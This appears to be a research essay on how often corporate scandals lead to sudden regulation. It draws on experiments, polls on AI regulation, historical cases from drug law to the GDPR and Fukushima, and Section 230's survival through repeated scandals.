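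Culpepper and colleagues explain the failures by noting that the Swiss trust their banks more than people in the other countries do, that the German article had peculiarities, and that Americans were in the last weeks of a heated presidential campaign. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the results were known. If the one for the United States is right, the effect of a scandal may depend a good deal on what else is in the news.

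### The Facebook experiment

The 2018 scandal over Facebook and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica is closer to AI. The consultancy obtained private information on as many as 87 million users through a Facebook app. Culpepper and colleagues used the scandal in an experiment in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in March 2023. They first asked people about technology regulation, and ten days later randomly gave them either an article on the scandal, modeled on real coverage, or one about a retailer. In all, 3,986 people completed both surveys.

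Support for regulation, again on a five-point scale, rose in all four countries. It rose by 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in the United Kingdom, the only difference between countries that chance could not easily explain. The researchers had not expected American opinion to change, because the largest technology companies are American. Salience rose more. People who had read about the scandal rated the regulation of technology companies as more important to them personally, by 0.44 points on average and by 0.55 in the United States and France.

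People on the left and the right reacted about equally. Among those who read the scandal article, the share who strongly supported regulation rose from 36 to 50 percent for centrists and conservatives and from 53 to 63 percent for progressives. These figures compare the same people before and after reading, not readers with non-readers, so part of the rise may come from answering the same questions twice.

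Readers of the scandal article were also angrier, by 1.58 points. The researchers estimate that anger accounts for more than 99 percent of the article's effects on support for regulation, on salience and on people's intention to take part in politics. That figure is probably too high, because their coefficients imply that anger raised salience by about 0.31 points (1.576 × 0.194), or roughly 70 percent of the article's 0.44-point effect. The method also assumes that no hidden trait makes people both angrier and more supportive of regulation. The experiment can't rule this out, because the researchers could randomize only what people read, not how angry it made them.

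The experiment ruled out one alternative explanation, that scandals only stir up people who are already angry. People who had not been angry at big technology firms before the experiment moved by 0.316 points, compared with 0.125 for those who had.

The article used in the experiment also mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability. This may have angered readers as much as the scandal itself, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A company that causes harm and avoids punishment may be in more political danger than one that pays promptly.

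### Hard and easy issues

Edward Carmines and James Stimson introduced the distinction between hard and easy issues in 1980. People have a gut reaction to an easy issue and already know which side they are on. They have to work out what they think about a hard issue, often with little information, so a news story can still change their minds. A technical subject can still be an easy issue. Climate science is very technical, but by 2015 most Americans had settled views on climate policy.

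Banking was a hard issue in every country in the *Banklash* study. In each one, at least 40 percent of people said they understood the important questions about finance only slightly well or not at all well. Scandals did not work as Culpepper and Lee would have hoped in the two cases of ExxonMobil and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

In 2015 the news site Inside Climate News revealed that Exxon's scientists had built good models of global warming as early as the late 1970s, while the company went on to stress how uncertain the science was. Culpepper told Grossmann that when his team later gave people coverage of the story, British, French and German readers wanted more climate regulation and came to see climate change as more important. In the United States, Democrats wanted more regulation but Republicans did not, and neither group gave the issue more weight.

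In a 2023 survey of 36,000 people, Culpepper and Lee found that Americans had typical opinions on climate but were unusually sure that they understood the issue well enough to have an opinion, according to Prospect. But Americans are also less angry at oil companies than Europeans are, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from fixed opinions.

FTX fits the theory less well. The exchange collapsed in 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, turned out to have been using its money for his own trading firm. More than 70 percent of Americans in Culpepper and Lee's survey said they did not know much about cryptocurrency, which makes it a very hard issue. Republicans and Democrats overwhelmingly agreed that Bankman-Fried had committed fraud, but only 31 percent of Democrats and 14 percent of Republicans blamed a lack of regulation. The figure was 42 percent among Democrats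 who first heard the news from a left-leaning outlet and 12 percent among Republicans who first heard it from a right-wing one.

Culpepper and Lee attribute the split to the coverage. Left-leaning outlets wrote about a failure of regulation, while right-leaning ones wrote about a dishonest man who was a big Democratic donor (he also gave to Republicans). They conclude that a scandal can also fail on a hard issue if the villain or the reporting is partisan. That seems right, but they drew the lesson after seeing the result. It makes their theory harder to test, because one can often find something partisan about a scandal that failed. Even among Democrats, only 31 percent blamed weak regulation.

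### Whether AI is a hard issue

AI looks like a hard issue, though less clearly than cryptocurrency does. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey of 1,397 American adults, 53 percent said they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI, and 46 percent said they did not know enough to say whether the people leading AI development represented their interests. That second figure was 56 percent among Republicans and 42 percent among Democrats, so Republicans may be somewhat more open to persuasion.

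An issue usually becomes easy when the parties take opposite sides and voters follow, so the gap between Democrats and Republicans is worth watching. Four polls from 2026 can be used to measure it. Quinnipiac asked whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, asked whether people wanted more regulation. The AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that favors regulation, asked about government review of the most advanced models before wide release, as reported in the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) reports the fourth, a May poll.

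| Poll | Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 88% | 59% | 29 points |
| Navigator Research, October | Wants more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| AI Policy Institute, in the Star-Telegram | Supports government review before release | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
| Fox News, May | Prioritizes protecting the public interest | 83% | 77% | 6 points |

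Majorities of both parties lean the same way on every question. The gap between them is widest on the question where people grade the current government, so some of that gap is probably loyalty to President Trump rather than disagreement about AI. The parties differ more about particular remedies. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* similarly finds that the parties are equally worried about AI but have different views on regulation.

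The exact levels are less reliable than the gaps because they depend heavily on the wording. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65 percent of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. A June poll for The Center Square let registered voters answer that there was "about the right amount" of regulation, and only 45 percent chose "too little".

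Some signs suggest that AI is becoming a partisan issue. In September, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that Democrats had a significant advantage on it. Two weeks later, Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported an AP-NORC poll in which few Americans thought either party had an advantage, though 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Climate change was among the least partisan US issues in the early 1990s but became one of the most partisan after politicians began to fight over it. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes movement both toward and away from partisanship on AI. Two Democrats and a Republican are starting a House caucus on AI safety, while prominent senators on the Democratic side, which is about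 to take control of Congress, are calling for a pause in AI development.

Most voters currently want more regulation, so another scandal would probably change few minds. In the Facebook experiment, people who were already angry at technology firms moved least, and in the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A scandal could do more to make AI a higher priority for voters, who still rank it below inflation and the economy, according to Navigator. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71 percent preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, but answering a poll doesn't require people to give up anything else they want from a candidate.

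The closest thing to a test on AI itself is reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025). In June 2024, some Americans read about how campaigns use AI to deceive voters, for example with faked recordings of candidates. Of that group, 38 percent agreed that governments should immediately stop and forbid the development and use of powerful AI for the time being, compared with 29 percent of those who had read nothing.

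In a follow-up with 4,451 people, the researchers named the party responsible for the deception, and neither its supporters nor its opponents liked it any less. Democrats became more willing to halt AI whichever party was responsible. Republicans had been more willing than Democrats at the start, at 39 percent against 28 percent. People blamed the technology rather than those who had misused it, so a developer could face demands for a ban over something a customer did.

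Culpepper told Grossmann that once an AI scandal comes, "you can bet you're going to get big AI regulation." He thinks the scandal could be a safety failure, perhaps in defense, or a financial crash if investors lose faith in the AI companies. By his theory, it should also matter who the villain is. A scandal at a company run by Elon Musk, whom many voters already see as partisan, might divide them as FTX did.

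### What the experiments leave out

In all these experiments, people answered questions soon after reading an article, so the results don't show how they felt a month later, and a bill can easily take longer than that to reach a vote. Everyone in the experiments also saw the news, which many voters would miss. On the other hand, Jungherr and colleagues point out that a short text may understate the effect of a real scandal, which people hear about repeatedly and discuss with friends. Nobody knows whether the experiments overstate or understate the effect overall.

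The experiments also measured only opinions and stated intentions. People who read about Cambridge Analytica said they were more likely to sign a petition, attend a protest or contact a representative, but the increase was statistically clear only in Germany and the United States. The evidence that anger then changes votes in a legislature comes from case studies, and a book about how scandals produce laws will dwell on those that did. Lee acknowledged this to Grossmann, saying that if you pooled every scandal, "The effect might not be that big", and that he and Culpepper were studying what scandals can do, not what they usually do. A company estimating the odds that a scandal will overturn permissive AI rules would find it more useful to know what scandals usually do.

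The hardest objection to answer is that corporate scandals may have already lost their power. Prospect raises this possibility because Culpepper and Lee's most compelling examples are at least ten years old, and audiences have since split further into separate news sources. Culpepper and Lee's experiments can't settle the question, because everyone who read about a scandal in a given country got much the same facts. The closest test is the bank articles that included comments from left-wing and right-wing parties, which worked as well as the plain version. But outside Switzerland, the left-wing and right-wing comments ended with virtually the same policy position, so readers never saw the parties disagree about what to do.

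California passed a privacy law in 2018, a few months after the more recent Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. Members of both parties in Congress criticized Mark Zuckerberg at hearings that spring, but Congress has still not passed a comprehensive privacy law.

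## How often scandals have produced sudden legislation

Learning what usually follows a scandal requires counting all scandals, including those that changed nothing. *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* (Hail, Tahoun and Wang, 2018) came closest to doing this. It listed 2,244 corporate scandals and 1,081 new regulations in 26 countries between 1800 and 2015, then tested whether scandals tended to come before regulation.

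### Two centuries of corporate scandals

Hail and colleagues found most of the scandals by searching the archives of leading newspapers, such as the Financial Times from 1888, and asked local experts to check the results. To count as a scandal, an event had to involve conduct that people considered wrong, hurt outsiders such as shareholders, and cause a public outcry. In 888 cases the company had misreported its finances. The others include insider trading, bribery and bank failures, such as the run on Britain's Northern Rock in 2007. The regulations are laws, standards and voluntary codes on financial reporting and investor protection, so they exclude drug safety laws, for example.

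There were about two scandals for every regulation, so many of the scandals probably led to no new regulation. The exact share is unclear because one law can address several scandals. The researchers counted 26 scandals and four new regulations in the United States for 2002, the year Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts.

A regulation that follows a scandal is weak evidence that the scandal caused it, because both are common enough to coincide by chance. On average, a country had at least one scandal in 29 percent of years and at least one new regulation in 21 percent. The researchers therefore used a lead-lag test (a Granger causality test). Suppose you want to predict whether Italy will adopt a new accounting rule this year, and you know in which of the past three years it adopted new rules, how rich it is and how high inflation is. If also knowing which of those years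 had scandals improves your predictions, then scandals "lead" regulation. This does not prove that they cause it, just as a falling barometer helps predict rain without causing it.

Scandals predicted new regulation, but the effect was small. A country with a scandal in each of the past three years was about 6 percentage points more likely to adopt a new regulation than an otherwise similar country with none. New regulations in each of the past three years raised the probability by about 13 points, so recent regulatory activity was a better predictor of new rules than recent scandals.

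The effect weakened as the researchers made the test stricter. When they allowed for years in which many countries regulated at once, it was only marginally significant. When they looked only at accounting scandals and accounting rules, it disappeared once they controlled for income and inflation.

Whether scandals lead to regulation also depends on the period. Hail and colleagues found a reliable effect between 1946 and 2015, but none between 1800 and 1945 or in the years since 1970 alone. They conclude that scandals led to regulation only from the end of the Second World War until the early 1970s. They suggest there was no earlier effect because few governments answered to voters and many countries acquired their laws through conquest or colonial rule.

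The finding of no effect since 1970, the period most like our own, is harder to interpret. The researchers recorded only whether a country had any scandal in a given year, and by then some countries had one nearly every year. Between 1970 and 2015, Japan had only eight years without a scandal and the United Kingdom had six. Countries with so few scandal-free years for comparison add little to the test, so it could miss a real effect.

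Regulation tended to follow scandals in 14 of the 26 countries, most strongly in Israel, Greece, South Korea and India. The United States was not one of the 14. Once the researchers controlled for income and inflation, the effect remained significant only in Greece, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Three is not many, since 26 such tests would produce one or two positive results by chance even if scandals had no effect anywhere. But a single country provides at most 216 years of data, and the test would often miss a modest effect. Hail and colleagues' summary for a general audience, *Can Regulators Prevent Corporate Scandals* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives only one sentence to the differences between periods and countries, so people who read only the summary may think the effect is more dependable than it is.

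Regulation also came before scandals. New rules in each of the past three years made a scandal about 12 percentage points more likely, and the link was significant in 15 countries. Companies may have moved their misconduct to areas the new rules did not cover, or the rules may have turned ordinary conduct into scandalous conduct. Many American companies treated bribes to foreign officials as an ordinary business expense until Congress banned them in 1977. The Securities and Exchange Commission then brought eight cases within ten years and more than 50 within twenty. Disclosure laws for AI, such as California's SB 53, could have a similar effect by revealing incidents the public would otherwise never hear about.

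Unusually for this field, the *Journal of Accounting Research* accepted the researchers' plan before they had results, which gave them less opportunity to pick the tests with the most striking results. The study's main weakness for the present question is that it gives the collapse of Enron the same weight as a minor embezzlement. If only the largest scandals change laws, an average over 2,244 scandals would hide that effect. The data also contain only 13 clear cases of deregulation, so they provide almost no evidence about how rules loosen at the end of a backlash cycle.

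### Ten financial booms and busts

*Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher, 2018), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, draws on existing histories of ten famous booms, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to Spain's housing boom of the 2000s. It examines how governments changed financial rules and supervision before and after each crash.

In nearly every case, governments loosened the rules or supervised banks less closely during the boom, then tightened up after the crash. Politicians often had money in the booming companies or close ties to the people running them. The governing party lost power after all but one of the crashes.

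Ireland's government openly favored light-touch regulation. In 1999, after scandals over tax evasion and fraud, an official inquiry found serious weaknesses in the central bank's supervision and called for an independent regulator. The government and the central bank resisted, and the regulator created in 2003 remained part of the central bank. It set broad principles and let banks decide how to meet them. It could require bank directors to sign statements that their bank was complying with its obligations, but it dropped the idea after the industry objected.

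House prices in Ireland rose by about 190 percent after inflation between 1996 and 2006, and by early 2013 they had fallen to half their peak. In 2010 a new law merged the financial regulator fully into the central bank, which began to supervise banks much more closely. Fianna Fáil, the governing party, suffered the worst defeat of any Irish government in the 2011 election. Bertie Ahern, who had been prime minister during the boom, had already described the creation of the regulator as one of the main mistakes behind the crisis.

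The Irish regulator was created in response to scandal, so a scandal can produce a new agency without producing strict rules. A growing agency is not necessarily strict either. Dagher found that the central bank's spending on staff rose throughout the boom.

Dagher's cases are better evidence of a backlash than of a sudden one. The table shows how long governments took to make the main change after each crash.

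| Boom | Crash | Main change in the rules | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Sea Bubble, Britain | 1720 | Bubble Act restricted new companies | None (it came before the crash) |
| Foreign bonds and mining shares, Britain | 1825 | New law allowed larger banks outside London | About half a year |
| Stocks and property, United States | 1929 | Securities Act and Banking Act, 1933 | Over three years |
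| Stocks and land, Japan | 1990 | New financial regulator after bank failures in 1997 | About eight years |
| Property, Sweden | About 1990 | Closer supervision but no overhaul | Not applicable |
| Corporate lending, South Korea | 1997 | Thirteen financial reform laws | Weeks |
| Internet shares, United States | 2000 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Over two years |
| Property, Ireland | 2008 | Central Bank Reform Act, 2010 | About two years |
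| Housing, United States | 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | About two years |
| Housing, Spain | 2008 | Overhaul of regional savings banks | About two years or more |

The British cases don't fit the theory well. The South Sea Company lobbied for the Bubble Act to stop other companies from competing for investors' money. Dagher counts the act as part of the backlash because Parliament kept enforcing it for a century after the crash. The 1826 banking law removed a restriction. Until then, no English bank except the Bank of England could have more than six partners.

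South Korea was the only country to rewrite its rules within weeks of the crash. In November 1997 the government proposed a financial reform bill, but it failed in the legislature because the ruling party feared it would hurt them politically. The government asked the IMF for help on 21 November. An opposition candidate, Kim Dae-jung, won the presidential election on 18 December, and on 29 December the legislature passed thirteen bills that closely resembled the rejected one. The IMF's loan and Kim's election probably contributed as much to the speed as public anger did.

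Dagher also compared countries using World Bank surveys of bank regulation between 2001 and 2011. Governments tightened their rules more where a crisis had cost them more. Dagher thinks voters' frustration was at least part of the reason, but does not claim the data prove this. If the explanation is right, a harm that costs taxpayers money might bring a stronger response than one that hurts only a company's investors.

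Dagher took most of the ten cases from a well-known ranking of financial bubbles, so they were chosen for the size of the crash, whether or not a law followed. This makes the pattern more convincing than one drawn from a list of famous laws. But the ten cases don't include booms that ended quietly, so we can't tell from them how often loose rules lead to a crash.

### Four well-known reversals

Individual cases show more clearly how a rule that has been stuck for years can suddenly pass.

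**American drug law, 1938.** A bill to replace the 1906 food and drug law came before Congress in 1933, and committees held hearings on it and its successors over the next two years. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), Congress had settled most of the arguments by 1937, but the legislation had stalled. That September the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its safety, which the law did not require it to test.

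Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the drug only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to recover it. President Roosevelt signed the new law on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths.

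Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, use the term "tragedy narrative" for accounts in which a dramatic event stirs the public and politicians respond with regulation, and note that scholars now repeat this narrative as a commonplace. It needs qualifying for the 1938 law. Someone had to connect the deaths to the law, and Walter Campbell, the FDA's commissioner, who was already pressing for stronger regulation, used the disaster to argue for it. The disaster also changed the bill. According to Ballentine, the section that gave the FDA control over new drugs was a response to the deaths and became the most important part of the law.

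After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress tightened the law again in 1962 by passing another bill that was already pending.

**European privacy law, 2014.** The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012. Prospect reports that Facebook, Amazon and Google lobbied against it, and that on 2 June 2013 the member of the European Parliament in charge of the bill complained that it had attracted more than 3,000 amendments. Four days later, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, an American intelligence contractor, on how the National Security Agency obtained data from technology companies. Viviane Reding, the commissioner responsible for the GDPR, presented it as Europe's answer to the disclosures. In March 2014, only ten members of the Parliament voted against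 it.

The GDPR was less sudden than this suggests. National governments did not agree on their version until June 2015, and the rules took effect in May 2018, almost five years after the leaks. Europe had had a privacy law since 1995, so the GDPR tightened an existing regime rather than replacing a permissive one. It also regulates companies much more than spies, although spying caused the scandal. A policy entrepreneur with a bill ready can apparently use a scandal that is only loosely related to it.

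The US House passed its version of the Dodd-Frank financial reform act in December 2009, but by April 2010 the bill was stuck in the Senate. On 27 April Senator Carl Levin questioned Goldman Sachs executives for 11 hours. The hearing ended the Republican filibuster, and the bill became law in July.

Even a shock as large as the financial crisis had not been enough to break the deadlock after more than a year and a half. A hearing broke it by giving the public a particular company to blame. But the law left regulators to write 390 rules, and they had completed only 267 by the end of 2015, according to Dagher.

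**German nuclear power, 2011.** In 2002 Germany's center-left government passed a law to phase out nuclear power. In autumn 2010 Angela Merkel's center-right coalition changed the law to let reactors run for an average of 12 more years. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan and led to meltdowns at the Fukushima plant. Three days later Merkel suspended the extension, and the government soon ordered the oldest reactors offline for three months. On 30 June the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

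Germany therefore reversed its policy by executive action within days and by legislation in under four months. No German reactor had failed, and the government's reactor safety commission reported in May that the country's plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and power cuts. The owners sued, and in 2016 Germany's constitutional court upheld the phase-out but ruled that they deserved compensation for some losses, including investments made because of the 2010 extension. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion.

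| Case | Proposal already available | Event | Time from event to law |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law | Bill introduced in 1933 | Elixir Sulfanilamide, autumn 1937 | About 8 months |
| GDPR | Draft of January 2012 | Snowden leaks, June 2013 | 9 months to the Parliament's vote, almost 5 years to taking effect |
| Dodd-Frank | House bill of December 2009 | Goldman Sachs hearing, April 2010 | About 3 months |
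| German nuclear phase-out | Law of 2002 | Fukushima, March 2011 | Under 4 months |

In all four cases, somebody had drafted most of the law before the event. This helps explain why the laws passed so quickly, because writing a complicated law takes time and public attention may not last. It also means that companies can often see strict rules coming by reading stalled bills.

In each of these cases, the event is also supposed to have removed an obstruction without changing anyone's mind. That describes Dodd-Frank well, at least by Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee's account, and it is a reasonable reading of the GDPR. It is only partly true of the drug law, because the bill itself changed before it passed.

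Germany is the hardest case because the government itself was the obstacle, and Merkel told the Bundestag that Fukushima had changed her view of nuclear power. Skeptics point out that her party faced a state election in Baden-Württemberg on 27 March, which it lost after governing there for almost 58 years. Whatever her motive, most Germans had opposed the extension of reactor lifetimes before the accident, so it seems more likely that Fukushima made it politically riskier to ignore them than that it changed the country's mind.

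### Scandals that led to no law

These four cases are famous because a law followed, which makes them poor evidence of how often laws follow. Suppose there are 200 scandals, and someone has already drafted a bill for 40 of them. Ten of the 40 lead to a law, and none of the other 160 do. A drafted bill helps in this example, but 30 of the 40 scandals that had one led to no law. A historian who studied only the ten laws would find a drafted bill behind each, and might conclude that a scandal and a drafted bill are enough to produce a law.

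One of the clearest cases of a shocking event failing to produce legislation came after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012. A Democratic and a Republican senator proposed requiring background checks for more gun sales, and polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported such checks. In April 2013 the proposal won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Even with a horrifying event, a ready proposal and public support, enough senators judged it safer to vote no. Most American voters had made up their minds about guns long before, which made this what Edward Carmines and James Stimson called an "easy issue".

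Researchers can also compare similar events in different places. In a 2002 article, Martin Lodge and Christopher Hood compared dangerous-dog laws in Britain and Germany to test the common belief that politicians respond to a media frenzy by reflex.

In May 1991 a pit bull terrier badly injured a six-year-old girl, Rucksana Khan, in Bradford. The Dangerous Dogs Act, which banned four types of dog, became law about ten weeks later. In June 2000 two dogs killed a six-year-old boy in a school playground in Hamburg. The city's government issued emergency rules within days, and other German states tightened theirs. The federal parliament restricted the import and breeding of certain dogs in 2001, but in 2004 the constitutional court struck down the breeding ban because the matter fell under the states' authority.

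Both governments acted fast, as the reflex theory predicts. But the theory does not explain what they did, which depended heavily on who had the power to act. Britain's Parliament could pass one law for the country in a few weeks, while in Germany each state had its own rules and a court could later undo part of the federal response.

British experience also fits poorly with the idea that worse harm brings stricter laws. In 1989 two Rottweilers killed an 11-year-old girl in Scotland, and Parliament responded with a modest law that strengthened the courts' powers over owners. Rucksana Khan survived, but the attack on her led to an outright ban on particular types of dog, which did not include Rottweilers. The government chose the ban over a compulsory register of dogs, for which animal charities had campaigned for years. Evidently, a bill need not be ready in advance if the law is short and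 simple.

Comparing a few dog attacks leaves out most of the attacks that led to no legislation. The better method is to take every event of one kind and see what followed. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin did this for US mass shootings in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), comparing state legislatures after a shooting with those in states and years that had none. Legislators introduced about 15 percent more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting. But the number of laws that tightened restrictions did not increase significantly, and Republican-controlled legislatures passed more laws that loosened them.

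Guns divide Americans much more than AI does now, so the second finding may not apply to AI, but the gap between bills and laws probably applies. A legislator can easily introduce a bill, and it shows voters that someone is responding, whereas a law has to get past everyone who can stop it. Hail and colleagues could not measure that gap for corporate scandals, because they recorded only adopted regulations and did not match each scandal to any law it produced.

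## Why some permissive regimes survive scandals and why strict rules are later loosened

For much of the past decade, members of the US Congress have proposed amending or repealing Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, but its main sentence has not changed since 1996. Section 230 shields websites from liability for what their users post. If a reviewer falsely writes that a restaurant poisoned its customers, the restaurant can sue the reviewer but usually not the review site.

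Congress meant Section 230 to be light-touch. Its stated aims, listed in the federal appeals court ruling *California v. Meta Platforms* (9th Cir. 2026), include keeping the market for online services "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". The immediate trigger was a 1995 decision in which a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards, which made it legally safer for a service to remove nothing.

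### The scandals Section 230 outlived

The first hard case for Section 230 came almost at once. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone posted ads on AOL for T-shirts joking about the attack, with the phone number of a man named Kenneth Zeran. Zeran received death threats and asked AOL to take the posts down, but more appeared. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL from liability even though Zeran had complained.

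Larger scandals followed. Russian operatives used Facebook to reach American voters before the 2016 election. In 2018 Facebook admitted it had not done enough to stop people from using it to incite violence in Myanmar. In March 2019 a gunman who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, streamed part of the attack live on Facebook.

By 2020 both presidential candidates, Donald Trump and Joe Biden, had called for repealing Section 230. That December Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal the section, and Congress overrode the veto. The next year the Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook's own researchers knew Instagram could harm teenage girls, and Congress again did not change the section.

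### The exceptions Congress made

Congress has amended Section 230 in response to a scandal once, in 2018. The scandal concerned Backpage, a classified advertising site. In 2016 an appeals court had ruled that Section 230 barred a suit by three women whose traffickers had advertised them on the site when they were minors. A Senate investigation then found that Backpage had edited advertisements to remove words suggesting that the person for sale was a child. The 2018 law, known as FOSTA, removes Section 230's protection against state prosecutions and federal civil suits over sex trafficking. It passed the House by 388 votes to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2.

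FOSTA is a narrow exception, and hardly anyone wanted to defend Backpage. Facebook and other large internet companies opposed an early draft but endorsed a revised one. The law may also have mattered less than its supporters expected. The FBI seized Backpage five days before Trump signed FOSTA, and by 2021 federal prosecutors had used its new criminal offense only once, according to the Government Accountability Office. Craigslist, another classified ad site, closed its personal ads rather than risk being sued over them.

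The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, which is roughly the duty Zeran wanted AOL to have, applied to one kind of content. The Act does not amend Section 230, although people often list it as an exception. The House passed it 409 to 2.

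### The courts moved before Congress did

Lawyers for injured users eventually found a way around Section 230 by suing over a product's design instead of the posts on it. The Ninth Circuit describes thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behavior, fail to check users' ages and help teenagers bypass parental controls. The trial judge ruled that Section 230 blocked some of these claims but let many proceed.

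Meta appealed immediately. A defendant normally has to wait until the end of a case to appeal, but a few kinds of legal immunity include a right not to stand trial, which the defendant would lose by waiting. Meta argued that Section 230 is an immunity of this kind because it provides that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. On 10 August 2026 the judges disagreed, holding that the section is a defense to liability and that Meta would have to wait until after judgment to appeal.

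Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that defends Section 230, argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that the ruling changes who can afford to rely on the law. Suppose a small gardening forum faces a baseless suit over a user's post that would cost $10,000 to have dismissed at the start but $500,000 to fight through a trial. If the early dismissal fails, the forum may delete the post and settle even though it would have won. Cope expects services to take down more speech as a result.

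Sixteen days after the ruling, and a week into a trial, Meta settled with 47 states. According to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026), it agreed to pay $17 billion, about a month of its 2025 revenue. Meta also agreed to cap children's daily time on its apps, stop sending them notifications during school hours and limit how they see "like" counts. The states' investigation followed the Wall Street Journal's 2021 reports, so that scandal did produce strict rules for one company, five years later and without a vote in Congress.

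Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), also written by a defender of the law, says the courts have been gradually weakening Section 230 for three or four years. The law is therefore a strong counterexample to the idea that big scandals overturn permissive rules, but a weaker one to the idea that scandals change what companies can get away with.

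### How a bill with 91 votes can fail

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would require platforms to take reasonable care to protect children from harms such as sexual exploitation and severe harassment. It passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024 and then stalled in the House (The Washington Times, 2026), where Speaker Mike Johnson never brought it to a vote. Children and Screens' *Policy Update February 2026* (2026) attributes this to House Republicans' fears that the bill would lead to censorship and violate the First Amendment.

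In June 2026 the House passed its own package by 267 votes to 117. The package combined parts of 14 proposals but left out KOSA's duty of care, and the Senate sponsors pronounced it "dead", according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*. On 5 August a Senate committee approved KOSA again, by a unanimous vote (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). By then, large majorities in both chambers had voted to protect children online, but for different bills.

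Suppose a bill has to pass five stages, such as two committees, two floor votes and a negotiation between the chambers, and has a 60 percent chance at each. Its chance of becoming law is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8 percent. If a scandal raises the chance at every stage to 90 percent, the total rises to 59 percent. Real stages aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but an event that worries every legislator at once helps a bill much more than one that persuades a single committee.

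Veto points guard only against legislation. They did nothing to stop the Ninth Circuit, and they wouldn't stop a president from issuing an order.

### Disagreement about the cause

Repealing Section 230 has support in both parties, which should make repeal easier than most reforms. The *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which would end the section two years after becoming law, has five Republican and five Democratic sponsors in the Senate. But the bill had not reached the Senate floor when Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, covered an event supporting it in 2026, even though a New Mexico jury had by then ordered Meta to pay $375 million over harms to children.

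Democrats and Republicans both criticize online platforms but have often disagreed about what is wrong. Many Democrats think platforms leave up too much harmful material, while many Republicans think they take down too much conservative speech. A law that made platforms liable for harmful posts would please these Democrats but alarm these Republicans, because platforms worried about lawsuits would delete more.

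Critics of Section 230 wanted different changes at a Senate hearing in March 2026, on the section's thirtieth anniversary. Riverfront Times' *Section 230 Reform Centers AI, Censorship, Children's Safety* reports that Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, planned a bill to stop government agencies from pressing platforms to remove speech. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute wanted platforms to keep the liability shield only if they met new requirements on privacy, transparency and letting rival services connect to theirs. The sunset bill would remove the shield altogether. A senator could agree with all the criticisms behind these proposals and still be unable to write a replacement that would get 60 votes in the Senate.

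The parties' split over what had caused the FTX collapse is a smaller example of the same problem.

### People who depend on the old rules

After thirty years, many people have built services that rely on Section 230, including hobby forums, local newspapers' comment pages and Wikipedia. In *Without CDA 230, Facebook will own the internet forever*, Doctorow (2026) argues that repeal would hurt small, well-run communities most because they are most vulnerable to legal threats. Doctorow is a prominent critic of large technology companies, so the law's defenders include people who do not want to help Meta.

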